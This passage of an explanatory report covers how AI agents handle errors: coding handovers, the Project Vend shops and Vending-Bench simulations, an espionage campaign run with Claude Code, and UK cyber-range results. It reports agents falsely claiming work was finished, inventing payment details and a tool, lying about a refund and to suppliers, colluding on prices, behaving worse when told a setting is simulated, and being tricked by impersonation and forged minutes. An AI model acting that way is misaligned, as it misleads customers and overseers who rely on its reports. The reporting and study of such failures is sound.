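| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 20.6 | 33.3% | 12.7% | 20.6 |

The losses ranged from 20.6 to 53.5 points on DeepSWE and from 20.6 to 34.9 on Terminal-Bench. Every model did worse no matter which of the three first agents' work it took over, so one unusually misleading agent doesn't explain the losses.

The rankings shifted when models inherited work, as they did in the terminal tasks with a changed condition. On DeepSWE, Gemini-3.8-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash fell from first and second place to third and fourth, while Qwen-3.8-Flash rose from last to second. In the clearest reversal, GLM-5.3-Flash led Qwen-3.8-Flash by 17.8 points when both started from scratch but trailed it by 15.2 points when both inherited work. Smaller differences, such as the three points between GPT-6-Sol and Qwen-3.8-Flash on inherited work, could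 easily be due to chance.

### Acceptance bias

Li and colleagues attribute most of the losses to what they call acceptance bias. An agent with this bias decides what remains to be done by looking at the inherited work, instead of checking that work against the request. Their evidence comes from DeepSWE, where they could track individual tests and files.

In 58.9% to 88.2% of failed runs, depending on the model, exactly the same tests failed at the end as at the start. The models were usually able to pass the tests that the inherited work failed. They passed 72.8% to 88.4% of these tests when they started from scratch, but only 14.4% to 47.7% when they started from the inherited work.

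The most direct evidence comes from files that the reference solution changes but the first agent didn't. Li and colleagues found that agents starting from scratch changed at least one such file in 40.5% to 47.9% of runs, compared with 6.7% to 15.0% for agents that inherited the first agent's work. The agents that inherited work often opened these files, so they had the chance to notice what was missing.

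The agents also kept most of what they inherited. In failed runs, 86.4% to 98.6% of the first agent's lines survived, and no agent discarded the inherited work to start over. Both are weaker evidence, because most of the inherited code worked and a good repair would have kept most of it too. Runs that kept more of the old code than usual succeeded less often, by 14.0 to 22.7 points for the three models Li and colleagues compared this way. But an agent that finds a defect has to change some lines to repair it, so changing more of the code could be a result of noticing defects as much as a cause of success.

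In a DeepSWE task called one-dump, Gemini-3.8-Flash inherited an encryption feature that failed 11 hidden tests. It reviewed the changes, ran the package's tests, which all passed, and submitted after 43 steps without changing any files. Like the first agent, it wrongly reported the work as finished, writing, "I have implemented the requested encryption package." The reference solution changes a file that the first agent never touched. When Gemini-3.8-Flash had started from scratch, it had changed that file and passed all 11 tests.

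In 11 of the 30 failed GPT-6-Sol runs that Li and colleagues read, the model identified the defect in the inherited work and tried to repair it. Gemini-3.8-Flash, Qwen-3.8-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash each did so in at most 2 of 30. Compared with starting from scratch, GPT-6-Sol took about as many steps, while the other models took 16% to 44% fewer.

In those 11 runs, recognizing the defect was not enough to fix it. Li and colleagues conclude that GPT-6-Sol's failures are more often failed repairs than accepted work. That seems too strong, since in the other 19 runs it didn't name the defect, didn't try to repair it, or both.

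### Whether the agents were wrong to trust the work

The DeepSWE losses are unlikely to be due to chance, since even the smallest is more than 18 of the 90 tasks. The Terminal-Bench results are much less certain, because there are only 21 tasks, so a loss of 20.6 points is about four tasks, and Li and colleagues give no confidence intervals.

The tested models are also not the strongest available. Three of the five are "Flash" models, companies' label for faster and cheaper versions, and GPT-6 Astra was not tested. A stronger model might check inherited work more carefully, as GPT-6-Sol sometimes did. But GPT-6-Sol still lost more than 30 points on both collections, and its loss on Terminal-Bench was the largest of all.

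A more basic objection is that the agents may have behaved sensibly. An agent that finds uncommitted edits in a project can reasonably assume that the user made them and wants to keep them. Deleting them without asking could be worse than leaving a bug in place, so the agents weren't at fault for never starting over. Real users would also often mention the earlier attempt, and Li and colleagues didn't test whether such a warning would help.

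This objection doesn't explain the neglected files, though. An agent can add a missing part without deleting anyone's work, and the agents had the full request, so they could work out what was missing.

There is also independent evidence that agents have trouble telling finished work from faulty work. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave five models 200 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified for which the correct fix was already in place. The right response was to leave the code alone, but the agents changed it in 35% to 65% of cases. The researchers also gave two of the models 150 tasks in which a weaker model had already applied a patch that didn't work:

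| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Changed code that was already correct | 35% | 40% |
| Changed code that had a faulty patch | 29% | 23% |
| Fixed the bug with the faulty patch in place | 8.7% | 5.3% |
| Fixed the bug in the same tasks without the patch | 27.3% | 24.4% |

Both models changed faulty code somewhat less often than correct code. The exact gap means little because the two sets of tasks differ, but the agents' decisions to change code seem to have depended little on whether it worked. The drop in the last two rows resembles the losses in SWE-Residual, which used different models and tasks.

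Gloaguen and colleagues told agents to reproduce the bug first and, if it was gone, to report that and stop. The agents then changed correct code less often, in 19.5% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11.5% for GPT-5.4 mini, but they left even more of the faulty patches alone. The agents may have checked too narrowly, since a faulty patch can remove the symptom in the bug report and still leave other cases broken.

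The permission to stop was essential. When told only to reproduce the bug and then fix it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly improved and GPT-5.4 mini made more needless changes than before. Some agents realized that the bug was already fixed but edited the code anyway.

### What to pass on to the next agent

In SWE-Residual, the second agent gets no record of what the first one did. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes an early test in which providing such a record made results worse. Stronger models took over Terminal-Bench tasks that a weak model, gpt-4o-mini, had failed. Unlike SWE-Residual, the test included failed attempts whether or not the first agent had declared them complete.

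The stronger models averaged 26.3% on Terminal-Bench from the normal starting point and 11.2% when they took over. Some of that drop may come from task selection, since Recovery-Bench contains only tasks that gpt-4o-mini had failed. The rankings changed here too, with Claude 4 Sonnet falling from first to third and GPT-5 taking the lead.

Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, also varied what the second agent received. The models did worse than normal when they got only the machine as the first agent had left it, worse still with a summary of the first agent's actions, and worst with the complete list. All of these models are old by late 2026.

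Newer results show that the value of the record depends on which model wrote it. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) studied coding tasks in which one model replaces another partway through. The researchers used two pairs, each with a cheaper, weaker model and a more expensive, stronger one: Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. The second model always kept the edited files, but the researchers varied what else it received. They measured how much of the gap between the two models' success rates each handover recovered, where 0% is the weaker model's success rate when working alone and 100% is the stronger model's.

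| What the second model receives besides the files | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trajectory | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| Summary by the first model | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Nothing | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

A stronger model did worse when given a weaker model's trajectory, while a weaker model did better when given a stronger model's. The reason may be that a trajectory passes on the first model's understanding of the problem, including its mistakes. In all four cases, the difference between having the full trajectory and having none was larger than chance would easily explain. However, Ganz and colleagues tested only two pairs of models and ran each task once per setup.

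For the Claude pair, discarding Haiku's work was better than continuing it. With Haiku's full trajectory, Opus solved 69.2% of tasks at an average cost of $1.61. Starting Opus from scratch would have solved 79.2% for $0.90, including the money already spent on Haiku. For the GPT pair, restarting also solved more tasks (83.7% instead of 67.5%) but cost more ($0.51 instead of $0.36).

A weaker model's record doesn't always hinder the model that takes over. On questions that required searching the web, Sol recovered 95.8% of the gap when given Luna's full trajectory. Search evidence remains useful even if a weaker model found it.

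Performance dropped little compared with SWE-Residual when the second model got only the files. Sol solved 79.7% of tasks with Luna's files and 83.7% from scratch, a loss of 4 points, and Opus lost about 7 points with Haiku's. One likely reason is that a message told the second model that another agent had worked on the task and that it should continue, which implied the work was unfinished.

Interrupted work can also contain signs that it is incomplete, which work submitted as finished may lack. In *Handoff Debt* (2026), another study of takeovers, the first agent saw a test fail and then edited the code again in 31 of 75 tasks, and the researchers could hand over the work at that point.

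However, SWE-Residual includes only work that turned out to be wrong, while some of the work that Ganz and colleagues handed over was probably on the right track. This could explain much of the gap between 4 points and 32. Telling the second model where the work came from also helped little. When Ganz and colleagues gave Haiku's full trajectory to Opus and told it that a different model had produced the earlier steps, its success rose only from 69.3% to 70.5%.

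### Catching a false report before the handover

The problem would be smaller if someone caught the false report before another agent built on it. Companies often use a language model to judge whether an agent has succeeded, but Advani found these judges unreliable. Given one false success and one real one, the best judge rated the false one as more suspicious only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Confident closing messages misled the judges. A simple program trained on the words in agents' messages was right about 83% of the time on tasks it hadn't seen.

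If reviewers could check only a tenth of the conversations, the simple program's selection would include 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge's. But half of the conversations the program flagged would be false alarms. It also did much worse when switched between airline and retail conversations, so a company would have to retrain it for each kind of work.

The judges in that experiment were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yang and colleagues got much better results with GPT-6 Astra, which compared each claim in a coding agent's report with the record of the agent's work. On a measure that penalizes both missed problems and false alarms, it scored 93% with a checklist of common kinds of false claim and about 80% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The same team wrote the checklist and labeled the reports, which may favor the checklist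 somewhat. The method also needs the record of the first agent's work, so someone has to run it while that record is available.

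## Running a small shop for months: Project Vend and Vending-Bench

In most of the tests so far, an agent worked for minutes or hours and then a program or a judge graded the result. When an agent runs a business, its mistakes affect it for longer. If it agrees to a bad price on Monday, it has less money for stock on Tuesday, and its customers remember the price. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, put an agent in charge of a real shop to see how it would cope.

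### The first month

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It could also search the web, send emails and keep notes. It needed the notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to take in at once.

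People did all the physical work, and Andon Labs employees restocked the shop for an hourly fee. The employees also acted as the wholesalers that Claudius emailed, but didn't tell Claudius this.

Claudius did some parts of the job well. It quickly found suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and it started a pre-order service after a customer suggested one. But the shop lost money. Anthropic doesn't give a total, though its chart shows the steepest drop when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. Claudius also missed easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind.

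### Four errors and what became of them

An employee asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, as a joke, and others then wanted one too. Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it noticed the pattern by itself. In the second phase, the inventory system always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, and some types of cube became profitable. It also helped that Andon Labs bought a laser machine to engrave them. The improvement lasted, but it came more from a change to the harness than from anything Claudius had learned.

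Claudius also made up payment details. Customers paid through the app Venmo, and for a time it told them to send money to an account that didn't exist. The failure was silent because a message with a wrong account number sends like any other. Anthropic doesn't explain how the mistake was discovered. It later gave Claudius a tool that creates payment links, so the agent no longer had to supply the details itself.

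The third error was giving discounts to almost everyone, and here Claudius got through most of the stages of recovery. An employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed and, after more discussion, announced that it would abolish discount codes. It had understood the problem and chosen a sensible remedy, but after further requests from customers it was offering the codes again within days. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to agree. That would also explain why it accepted the criticism so readily.

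The strangest error started on 31 March 2025, when Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent person called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius responded irritably and threatened to find another restocking service. It then claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes, it sent many alarmed emails to Anthropic's security staff.

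Claudius then realized that it was April Fools' Day. Its notes describe an imaginary meeting in which security staff told it that someone had modified it as a joke to believe it was human. It told employees this story and went back to work. This was loosely a recovery, because Claudius no longer believed it was human and the shop could continue. But it recovered by inventing another false explanation, not by finding the cause. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how Claudius got out of it. The setup was partly misleading, since Claudius had been told it was using email when it was really using Slack.

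Telling an agent that it is wrong doesn't always help. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says its agents usually apologized and corrected themselves when someone challenged a false statement. But one agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled an Amazon shopping cart. When one of Andon Labs' founders doubted this, the agent invented a name and a list of inputs for the tool. When he threatened to shut the agent down, it promised to stop using the tool but never admitted that the tool didn't exist.

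### New models, tools and procedures

The second report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers the months up to December 2025. In this period Claudius ran first on Claude Sonnet 4 and then on Sonnet 4.5. It had software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for checking prices, and a tool for setting itself reminders. It still couldn't pay for anything without a person. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

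The results were much better. Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare, although Anthropic says the shop still couldn't reliably make a profit even on its most popular items.

According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was a simple procedure that required Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before replying to a customer who asked for it. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. The procedure prevents some errors without requiring the agent to get better at noticing them.

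A second agent, Seymour Cash, was less useful. Anthropic made it the CEO to keep Claudius focused on profit. Discounts fell by about 80% and Claudius gave away half as many items. However, Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic notes that both meant giving up the revenue entirely. Anthropic suggests that the shop may have become profitable despite its CEO.

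The two agents ran on the same model, so Seymour Cash had many of Claudius's weaknesses. They sometimes chatted through the night about "eternal transcendence", in increasingly grand language. A third agent, which designed and sold branded clothing and other merchandise, did better. Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's.

The results don't show how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the tools and procedures, because Anthropic kept changing all of them, often close together, and had no unchanged shop for comparison. The customers' behavior changed too, as employees gradually got tired of pressing Claudius for deals. Anthropic had machines in three cities and could have tried different setups in different places, but it published only the combined profits.

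### Customers who try to fool the agent

Many of Claudius's customers tried to make it fail. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users, who usually tried to trick each agent several times a day. The machines had made more than $14,000 in sales, but none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs regularly stepped in.

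An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 announced a "Happy Hour" and sold $50 of store credit for $1. A customer offered $1,000 for 1,000 of these credits, and the agent agreed to give him $50,000 in store credit. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit he had just received. It also agreed to sell another customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1.

The agent began to recover when somebody asked it whether the offer was financially viable. It worked out that the orders would cost about $493,000 and bring in $40, and it asked Andon Labs what to do. It then cancelled the orders made during the Happy Hour, but its message still described the customer's $1,000 as a major cash injection, although he had paid with store credit. Andon Labs says that reminding an agent of its goal often gets it back on course, so a simple outside question can start a recovery that the agent wouldn't have started alone.

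Other attempts failed only because a person had to approve the last step. In one, customers created a Slack profile identical to an Andon Labs employee's and persuaded an agent to sell Apple MacBooks for $5 each, but a person still had to make the purchase. Slack showed the agent only the user's name, so it had no good way to tell the two profiles apart.

The agents could also lose track of who was in charge. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, Andon Labs' founders describe a vote Claudius held to choose a name for its new CEO. One employee convinced Claudius that Apple's chief executive had pledged the whole company's votes, which added 164,000 votes for the employee's suggestion. Another persuaded it that the vote was for the job itself, and Claudius announced that he had won. Anthropic's staff had to step in to give the position to Seymour Cash.

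During the second phase, Anthropic let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test both the original and the improved setup in their newsroom. The shop started with $1,000 and, according to Futurism, ended in financial ruin after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. The version with a CEO also went wrong. A reporter gave Claudius a forged document and invented board minutes stating that the board had suspended all for-profit sales and Seymour Cash's power to approve decisions. An agent whose only information about its company comes from what people send it has little to check such a document against.

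### A store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to businesses that are open to the public. The company signed a three-year lease on a store in San Francisco. An agent called Luna runs the store and has hired two people to work there. Luna has tools for scheduling staff, but it lost track of these tools and started keeping the schedule in its own notes. It then closed the store at weekends. When someone asked why, it said it had decided to give the team a break, but the scheduling tools showed that it had assigned people to work on those days.

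A saved schedule doesn't help much if the agent forgets to check it, and Luna's explanation made the mistake sound deliberate. Human managers also explain away their mistakes, but Luna could have found the correct record with one tool call.

The Stockholm café's agent bought a large quantity of tomatoes two weeks before the opening, and they had rotted by opening day. A later summary in Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs* puts the café's sales at 44,000 Swedish kronor, but sales alone don't show whether the café makes a profit.

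The office shops have also improved further. Andon Labs' founders say that newer models rarely quote prices that are too low, and that Claudius and Seymour Cash now divide the work sensibly. They still get in each other's way. In one case, Seymour Cash told Claudius not to buy an item because Seymour Cash would buy it, but Claudius had already started the checkout and read the message too late.

### How simulated shops collapsed

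Project Vend grew out of *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a simulation in which an agent ran a vending machine for up to 2,000 messages. The agent started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. It emailed suppliers, whose replies were written by another language model, and sent instructions to a helper agent that stocked the machine and collected the cash. A run ended early if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the value of the agent's cash and unsold stock at the end.

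Each model had five runs, and one person without any preparation did the task once:

| | Average final value | Worst run | Fewest items sold in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 108 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the best average, but it made money in only three of its five runs, while o3-mini did in four of five. An owner with a single machine might reasonably have preferred o3-mini. The worst scores look better than they should, because an agent that gives up and sells nothing loses only $2 a day.

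Most of the collapses began with the same small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had already arrived. They often came later in the day, so the helper reported that it had nothing to put in the machine. Waiting or checking again would have solved this, but the agent treated the error message as a sign of a much bigger problem.

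In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent wrongly believed that ten days without sales would end the business. It looked for a support team that didn't exist and then declared the business closed. When it saw that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as cybercrime. After that it refused to continue, however often the harness prompted it. This is another case of one error leading to the next. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, believed a supplier had cheated it and sent daily threats of legal action, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. The goods had arrived, but Haiku had checked its stock only once, before the delivery.

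An agent could still recover late in a run. Gemini 2.0 Flash concluded early in one run that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it inferred from the date on a delivery email, which had been in its inbox for most of the run, that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock them. It then filled the machine and made some sales.

Backlund said in the 2026 interview that the main lesson was that very full contexts made models break down. The paper's evidence for this is mixed. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory, which fits that explanation. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, and across the models, when the memory filled up hardly correlated with when sales stopped.

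### Newer models and the second edition

Vending-Bench 2 runs for a simulated year and scores models only on the money in the bank at the end. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists the complications that Andon Labs added, including dishonest suppliers, late or missing deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. The published score is an average of five runs, so it doesn't show how much a model's results vary.

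Scores have risen quickly. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives early 2026 results of $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. TechFeed reports that Claude Opus 5 took first place in July 2026 with an average of $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a person with a good strategy could make about $63,000, more than five times as much, but this figure has not been measured.

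Total collapse now seems rare in the simulation. Backlund says that models now always last the full year, whereas most early models stopped selling long before their runs ended. Models have become better at recovering from misread deliveries and similar problems, but they still make much less money than Andon Labs thinks possible.

A higher score doesn't always mean better shopkeeping. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired chocolate bar, then reasoned that every dollar mattered and never paid it. In the interview, one of the hosts said that such lies carry no penalty in the simulation, while a real customer might complain publicly or tell the bank.

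Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved more honestly than its recent predecessors but earned less. Its weaknesses included poor robustness against adversarial agents. The dishonest tactics returned with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how the model lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer from a competitor.

Vending-Bench Arena is a competitive version in which several agents run machines near one another and can trade or email each other. In a round from July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. An agent in the Arena therefore has to adapt to others that break their word,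 which the original simulation never required.

### What the simulation leaves out

The original Vending-Bench simulates customers with a formula that calculates each day's sales from the price, the day of the week, the weather and the range of products, with some random variation. These simulated customers can't ask for a tungsten cube or pretend to be an Andon Labs employee. Andon Labs' founders expected Claudius, which ran the real shop, to study its sales data and stock the snacks that sold best. Instead, most of the shop's activity came from people chatting with Claudius and ordering odd things.

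As a result, agents in the simulation failed mostly by misreading an event and then acting on the mistake by themselves, while Claudius failed mostly by agreeing with people. A model could become excellent at waiting for deliveries without getting any better at refusing a discount, so a good score on the first edition of Vending-Bench is little evidence that it can say no to people. The later editions are closer to real life because they include refund demands and dishonest suppliers, but someone still had to think of each trick in advance.

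Other researchers have broadened the simulations. *AutoVend* (2026) has agents operate vending machines at several sites and examines how their performance changes with the size of the business. It also lists recent tests set in online stores and a supermarket, and notes that it is hard to tell from a final balance why an agent succeeded or failed.

Even with more realistic customers, a simulation may be a poor guide to how a model would treat real people. Andon Labs' founders say that models are very good at working out that they are in a simulation. When they told a model that it was in one and that its actions affected nobody, it behaved worse.

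Real shops avoid this problem and can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, such as two Slack users with the same name. They also run long enough to show whether a correction lasts. Claudius's announcement would have counted as a success in a single test session, but the discounts returned within days.

These deployments are much worse for measuring how common a failure is. Andon Labs reports some of the tricks that worked but not how many failed, so we can't calculate how often an agent gives in, even with 500 users. Petersson, a co-founder, acknowledges that two public businesses are too few to show which models can make a profit. The customers are also unusual. AI company employees try to fool an agent far more often than ordinary shoppers would, but they do it for fun, and a professional fraudster would have more reason to keep going.

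The profits also reflect the work of supervisors who step in. The shop lost no money on the $5 MacBooks because a person controlled the purchase, and the Happy Hour might have bankrupted it if nobody had questioned the idea. An agent working alone would probably have done worse.

### When a person takes over the call

Some companies make this human help part of the product. Meta's personal agent, Muse, can phone American businesses to book appointments, check stock or get quotes. According to internal posts that Reuters reported on in September 2026, Meta tested a "human concierge" feature that let Muse pass a request to a trained contractor, who then made the call. Meta turned the feature on for half of its employees. Shivam summarizes the Reuters report in *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*.

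One employee reported that an insurance company kept hanging up when it recognized an AI caller. Muse may have made no mistake, so it can't fix this by correcting its own work. It could try another company or another contact method, but if the user needs an answer from this insurer by phone, having a person call is an effective workaround.

A Meta vice-president reported that human callers succeeded 95% to 98% of the time in tests, and that calls made only by the AI succeeded less often. The report doesn't include the AI's success rate. If the contractors mainly received calls that Muse had failed to complete, their success is more impressive, because those calls were probably harder than average.

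Human help can also create problems. Employees worried that contractors might see private information, and one reported that a contractor had made a racist remark during a call. Meta said feedback had been overwhelmingly positive and that it would add safety and privacy protections before releasing the feature.

Google used a similar arrangement for Duplex, an earlier system that phoned restaurants and other businesses. In 2019 about a quarter of its calls began with a human caller, and people had to step in on 15% of the calls the AI began, so a person was involved in roughly 36% of all calls. Duplex was designed to recognize when it couldn't finish a call and to alert an operator. This handover works only if the agent notices it is stuck, and Claudius gave out the wrong payment account without any sign that it had noticed a problem.

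## Multi-step network intrusions: a 2025 espionage campaign and the UK test range

Meta and Google had people take over phone calls that their agents couldn't finish. People had a similar role in an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. An agent did most of the work of breaking into computer networks, and its operators decided when it could go further. An intrusion is a long chain of steps, most of which depend on earlier ones, so an uncorrected error can end the whole attempt.

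### Who did what in the campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

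The group ran several instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a harness that gave each one small tasks without the wider context. The harness kept track of each intrusion, sometimes over several days, and moved it from one stage to the next. Most of the other software was ordinary security tools that anyone can download. The work was divided as follows:

| Stage | Claude's part | The operators' part |
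|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organizations |
| Examining a target for weaknesses | Nearly everything | Decided whether to go ahead with the break-in |
| Moving through the network | Nearly everything | Decided whether Claude could use stolen logins |
| Finding and sorting data | Nearly everything | Decided what to take and keep |
| Keeping records | Everything | None |

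Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The three decisions in the middle of the table took the operators little time. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and an operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours and an operator for 5 to 20 minutes.

Anthropic is the only source for this account, and there are reasons to doubt its estimate of Claude's share of the work. The company names no victims and publishes none of the technical traces that other researchers could use to check its account. It inferred Claude's share from the number, speed and pattern of requests, which is a poor guide to who contributed most because one good decision by an operator can matter more than thousands of automated requests. Anthropic also acknowledges that it can see only the group's use of Claude. The estimate omits any work the group did by hand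 or with another company's model, so the operators' true share may be larger.

### Why checking became the bottleneck

Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained logins that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. Anthropic reports that the operators therefore had to check all of its results carefully, and considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

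Some of these claims are easy to check, since trying a login shows whether it works. Judging whether a document is secret or valuable is harder, because it requires knowing what is already public and what the client wants. Claude may have been especially bad at such judgments because it saw only small pieces of the operation.

Adding more agents speeds up everything except the operators' checking. Suppose agents work on 30 targets at once and each target needs a decision every four hours. At 10 minutes per decision, the operators need five hours to handle every four hours of the agents' work, so one person can't keep up. Ten minutes may be enough to read a report but not to test its claims. Anthropic doesn't say how long the testing took.

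Skipping the checks would have saved operators time but let errors through to later stages. Claude's detailed notes let one operator take over from another and let the group resume an intrusion after a break. A false entry in those notes could have misled whoever relied on it next, much as the unfinished code in SWE-Residual misled the agents that inherited it.

The operators didn't have to recover every failed intrusion, though. If "a handful" means five, about one attempt in six succeeded. At that rate, a group that makes 30 independent attempts has a 99.6% chance of getting into at least one organization. But the group has to know which attempts succeeded, so a false report of success sets it back more than an accurate report of failure.

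### The arithmetic of a 32-step attack

Anthropic's report doesn't show how often the chain of steps broke or where. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, has better data on this from simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

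AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished the range. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of its 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

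If the steps are independent and equally hard, the formula for long tasks can be turned around to give the success rate per step:

success per step = (share of runs finished)^(1/32)

This gives a per-step success rate of 0.3^(1/32), or 96.3%, for the first version of Mythos Preview and 0.6^(1/32), or 98.4%, for the newer one. A gain of about two percentage points per step was enough to double the completion rate. The chance that a step ended the run fell by more than half, from 3.7% to 1.6%.

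This improvement could have come from making fewer errors or from repairing more of them, and AISI's results don't show which. For example, if the error rate were constant at one step in ten, the recovery rate would have had to rise from 63% to 84% to account for the improvement.

The 96.3% figure is also a success rate for steps, not single actions. A step is a result that the agent has to reach, and it can make many failed attempts on the way. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) per run, or about 3 million per step. The percentage also depends on the size of the steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the same 32 steps into nine milestones, and the two versions succeeded at 87.5% and 94.5% of milestones.

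Ten runs is also a small sample. Two equally good models would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time, so the newer version could have done better on this range by luck. Its results on a second range, described below, make a real improvement more likely.

### Where the runs stalled

The averages suggest that some steps were much harder than others. If every step had been equally risky, a model that finished 30% of its runs would have averaged about 18 steps across all runs and about 12 in the unfinished ones. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps overall, so its seven unfinished runs averaged about 18. It apparently got through the early part of the range fairly reliably, then reached a few steps that often stopped it.

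The results for Opus 4.6 are similar. If all steps were equally hard, a model that averages 16 steps would be expected to finish about two runs in ten, but Opus 4.6 finished none. There were too few runs for either result to be conclusive, but failures that cluster at certain points would fit the pattern on ShellBench and METR's tasks.

AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on the systems that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview never finished it. AISI reports that the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could have attacked the industrial part. The newer version finished the range in 3 of 10 runs.

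Linking the steps seems to have been the hard part. In AISI's collection of separate cyber tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six tasks that take an expert more than eight hours. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' cyber skills, found a similar weakness with *CyScenarioBench*, its test of longer attacks. Models that did well on single tasks often failed when they had to put those tasks in order or fix errors they had caused.

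### What a human check is worth

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much operators like those in the espionage campaign could help. If an agent finishes 30% of its 32-step runs alone, and the steps are divided into four equal stages, it gets through each stage 74% of the time. If a person between stages always recognizes a failure and sends the agent back for one more attempt, the first three stages each succeed 93% of the time. The last stage has no person after it and stays at 74%, so the agent finishes 60% of its runs.

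In this example, three human checks double the completion rate, which matches the gain from upgrading to the newer version of Mythos Preview. The example is optimistic because it assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first, and retries on ShellBench were not independent. Anthropic doesn't report how often the GTG-1002 operators sent Claude back or corrected it, so they may have contributed more or less to recovery than in this example.

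### What larger budgets changed

Models got further on The Last Ones when they could use more tokens, and recent models benefited the most. Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would have kept improving with more.

The separate cyber tasks show the same effect. AISI normally limits agents to 2.5 million tokens on these tasks to compare new models with old ones. AISI found that GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks under this limit, and at all six without it.

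A larger token budget gives an agent more room to reason and more chances to try something else after a failure. A completion rate at 100 million tokens therefore partly measures recovery by persistence. Persistence worked on The Last Ones because failed attempts used up tokens but had no other consequences. The range had no active defenders, and AISI didn't penalize agents for actions that would have set off security alerts. The network was also small and weakly protected, and the agent started with access to it.

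### A harder range, solved in every completed run

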